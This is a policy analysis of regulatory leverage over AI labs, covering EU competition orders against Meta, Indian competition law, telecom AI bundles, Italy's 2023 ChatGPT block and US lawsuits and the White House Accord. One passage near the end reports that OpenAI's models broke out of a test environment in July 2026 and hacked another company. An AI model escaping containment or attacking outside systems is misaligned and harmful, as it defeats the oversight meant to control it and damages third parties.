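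The Commission then acted for the wider European market. In March 2026 Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes this as the second such emergency order under its current competition rules. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years and that the decision rejected Meta's argument that technical pressure justified keeping rivals out. Meta objected and planned to appeal, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

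The order shows that a regulator can change within months how assistants reach users. Meta's dominance of messaging gave the Commission its legal basis, so in this case scale did provide leverage. But the Commission used it to give every rival access on the old terms, and its announcement includes no safety conditions. An assistant with weak protection for teenagers gets the same free access as one with strong protection, though other laws still apply to both.

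The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, has a similar aim. It requires Google to let other companies' services work with Android's features as well as its own do. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI services that compete with Gemini. The Act lets Google take strictly necessary steps to protect the integrity of its operating system. This exception could keep out an assistant that stole passwords, but it concerns the phone's security, and Google, which competes with the assistant's maker, decides first whether to use it.

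ChatGPT could come under the Digital Markets Act. The Act's list of regulated services includes online search engines but not generative AI, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's new status makes designation conceivable. The criteria for designation include at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Designation would require OpenAI to treat competitors fairly and let users move their data, so it would probably weaken lock-in without adding safety duties.

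The largest giveaways took place in India, but the Competition Commission of India appears to have issued warnings without opening a formal inquiry into the free AI offers. Its chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, said in March 2026 that it was ready to act against anti-competitive conduct in AI, according to Lokmat Times' *CCI may step in if AI leads to anti-competitive practices* (2026). In September she warned that AI could worsen practices such as discriminatory pricing, according to the OECD's *Indian Regulator Warns AI May Accelerate Anti-Competitive Practices in Digital Markets* (2026). In its own study of the AI market, the regulator favoured waiting for proof that a company had done harm before intervening, according to ProMarket.

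Precedent makes it harder to bring a case against the offers. In 2017 the regulator dismissed a complaint by Airtel about Jio's free calls and data, on the ground that a newcomer without a dominant position can give its service away. No AI company, except possibly OpenAI, is clearly dominant in India's market for assistants. NLIU CLT's *Material Influence in the Age of AI* (2026) considers merger law as another route. Amendments passed in 2023 gave the regulator more power over deals in which one company gains "material influence" over another. A year-long promotional contract would probably not qualify.

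### Putting safety conditions on a giveaway

Telecom operators already need a licence, so a regulator could conveniently let them bundle an AI plan only if its supplier met certain requirements. For product safety, these might be age checks and tests of how the assistant responds to people in distress. For catastrophic risk, the supplier could have to show that outside experts had tested its most capable model, even if that model was unreleased.

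Live Mint's *India’s Telecom-AI Bundles* (2025) proposes that India's telecom regulator extend its service and consumer protection standards to AI companies whose products come with phone plans, and write encryption, data limits and other technical safeguards into permits for bundling. It cites the central bank's outsourcing rules, which hold banks responsible for their suppliers. The telecom regulator's current rules don't cover extra services that operators include with a plan. India's net neutrality rules stop operators from charging different data rates for different content, but apparently don't restrict bundles, according to The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*.

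No regulator appears to have attached a condition about catastrophic risk to a bundle or a default placement. Live Mint's proposal concerns privacy, disclosure and competition.

Such a condition would have limited force, because a lab will accept it only if it costs less than the channel is worth. In the earlier example, where one free user in twenty eventually subscribes, each free user brings in about ₹168 in expected subscription income. A bundle that attracts 50 million people is then worth ₹8.4 billion, or about $95 million, before the cost of serving them. A lab would probably agree to an outside audit costing a few million dollars in return for that income, but it would not delay its main model worldwide by several months.

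The lab could also bypass the operator. OpenAI gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go directly, so a rule for bundles alone would penalise companies that use partners and miss the largest giveaway. A condition on every assistant with more than a set number of Indian users would cover both, but it would need a new law or a broad reading of an existing one.

### Why looser lock-in could sharpen the race

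Competition authorities want users to be able to switch easily, and this could make labs either more or less hasty. Bloomberg Law reported that Google's default contracts must now come up for renewal every year, which gives rivals an annual chance to win a phone maker's business. A lab may hurry to have its best model ready for the negotiation. But a lab that loses one year can try again the next, so losing does it less harm.

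Gan's race model gives a way to compare the two effects. With three labs, each accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least 0.083. If a competition remedy lets a fourth lab catch up and nothing else changes, the threshold rises by nearly half, to about 0.123, making each lab less willing to wait.

Easier switching should also lower *κ*, Gan's measure of how decisive an early finish is, because the lab that finishes first keeps fewer of its customers. With four labs, *κ* would have to fall by about 36% to bring the threshold back to 0.083, so by this calculation a remedy that adds one lab slows the race only if it lowers *κ* by more than that. A remedy that makes switching easier without adding a serious competitor slows the race even if *κ* falls by less.

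The calculation assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't grow with the number of labs. Gan also considers the case in which each lab adds its own fixed danger. Labs may then slow down as their number rises, but the total risk still goes up in his examples. In the search experiment, many people stayed with Bing once someone had moved them to it. This suggests that changing defaults would first redistribute users, possibly many of them, even if few ever chose to switch.

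In Gan's model, forced sharing has a clearer effect than looser contracts. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. The Google judgment requires some sharing of search data, but such data help an assistant find web pages and reveal little about how to build a stronger model. An order to share capability research would also give it to foreign rivals and to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

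### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day. The Garante then listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

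In those four weeks OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, and let people ask for false information about them to be deleted. It also made Italian users confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, but relied on their own answers. OpenAI changed little about the model itself. It acknowledged that correcting a model's errors about a person was technically difficult, so it offered deletion instead.

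The block did some harm, though researchers disagree about how much. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks.

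Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed companies. That seems a large gap for a service that was four months old and blocked for one month, so part of it may reflect investors' fear of further restrictions.

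The episode supports both claims about scale. The regulator got most of what it asked for within a month, because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users and feared that other European countries would follow. But programmers' output recovered quickly and people turned to tools like Tor, which suggests that a block becomes less effective as people find ways around it. ChatGPT was also new then, and few people had built their work around it. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million but did not block ChatGPT again. The next major chatbot it blocked, in January 2025, was DeepSeek, a new Chinese service without an established Italian user base.

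TikTok is the closest precedent for regulating a service with a mass audience. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the American business, which had about 170 million users, or lose access to app stores. When the deadline came in January 2025, the app went dark for less than a day, and the president then postponed enforcement several times. The law did force a sale to a group of mostly American investors, but it closed a year after the deadline. A lab with a billion users might expect similar delays.

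### Lawsuits, subpoenas and the White House Accord

American authorities have mostly chosen tools that leave the service running. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. A large user base strengthens such suits because it produces more victims and because penalties under consumer law often rise with the number of violations.

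The states can probably obtain changes to ChatGPT through a settlement or judgment. They are less likely to obtain anything about models that no consumer has used, because their claims rest on harm to users and on what OpenAI told them.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has asked broader questions. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The agency relies on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It pursued Anthropic despite the company's small consumer audience, so the size of a lab's user base was evidently not what drew the agency's attention.

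Regulators might be able to use laws against deceiving customers to address catastrophic risk. If a lab tells customers it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, a regulator could investigate whether it misled them, and would not need to show that a chatbot injured anyone. But these laws would hold a lab only to what it has promised, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

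The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't depend on companies' user bases. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which has no mass-market assistant, agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards would follow by the end of January 2027.

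Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose how much computing power goes to capability research, but he allows that its audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work. In his model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of the 5% he starts with, the risk of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common limit on research would reduce it to about 4%. Auditors can check that a lab does the work it promised, but the Accord sets no research limit for them to enforce.

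### How far the leverage reaches inside a lab

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. No customers were using the models, so a law that regulates ChatGPT as a search engine would hardly have covered the tests. OpenAI itself decided on the pause that followed in August, which did not interrupt service to customers.

Regulators have gained more influence over OpenAI's decisions through company law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because a nonprofit controlled it and they oversee charities. They obtained a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A company that had not begun as a charity would not have needed their consent.

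A government could in principle bar a lab from serving more than 45 million people unless inspectors could examine the lab's internal models. OpenAI, Google and Meta would find this condition hard to refuse, because much of their revenue or reach comes from consumers. Anthropic earns less than a fifth of its revenue from personal subscriptions and could give up most of its free users without much immediate loss, although it has warned that individuals who start on its free tier help bring in business customers.

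The threat would also be hard to carry out, because a government that cut off 159 million people over a model they had never seen would have to justify it by a danger it could not show them. A rule that stopped a lab from adding new users or launching its next model would harm the public much less, since nobody would lose what they already had. It would also put more pressure on a growing lab, which depends on winning people who haven't yet chosen an assistant. Even then, a lab might forgo the subscriptions and users that a launch would bring and keep its strongest models for its own research, in order to reach automated research before its competitors.
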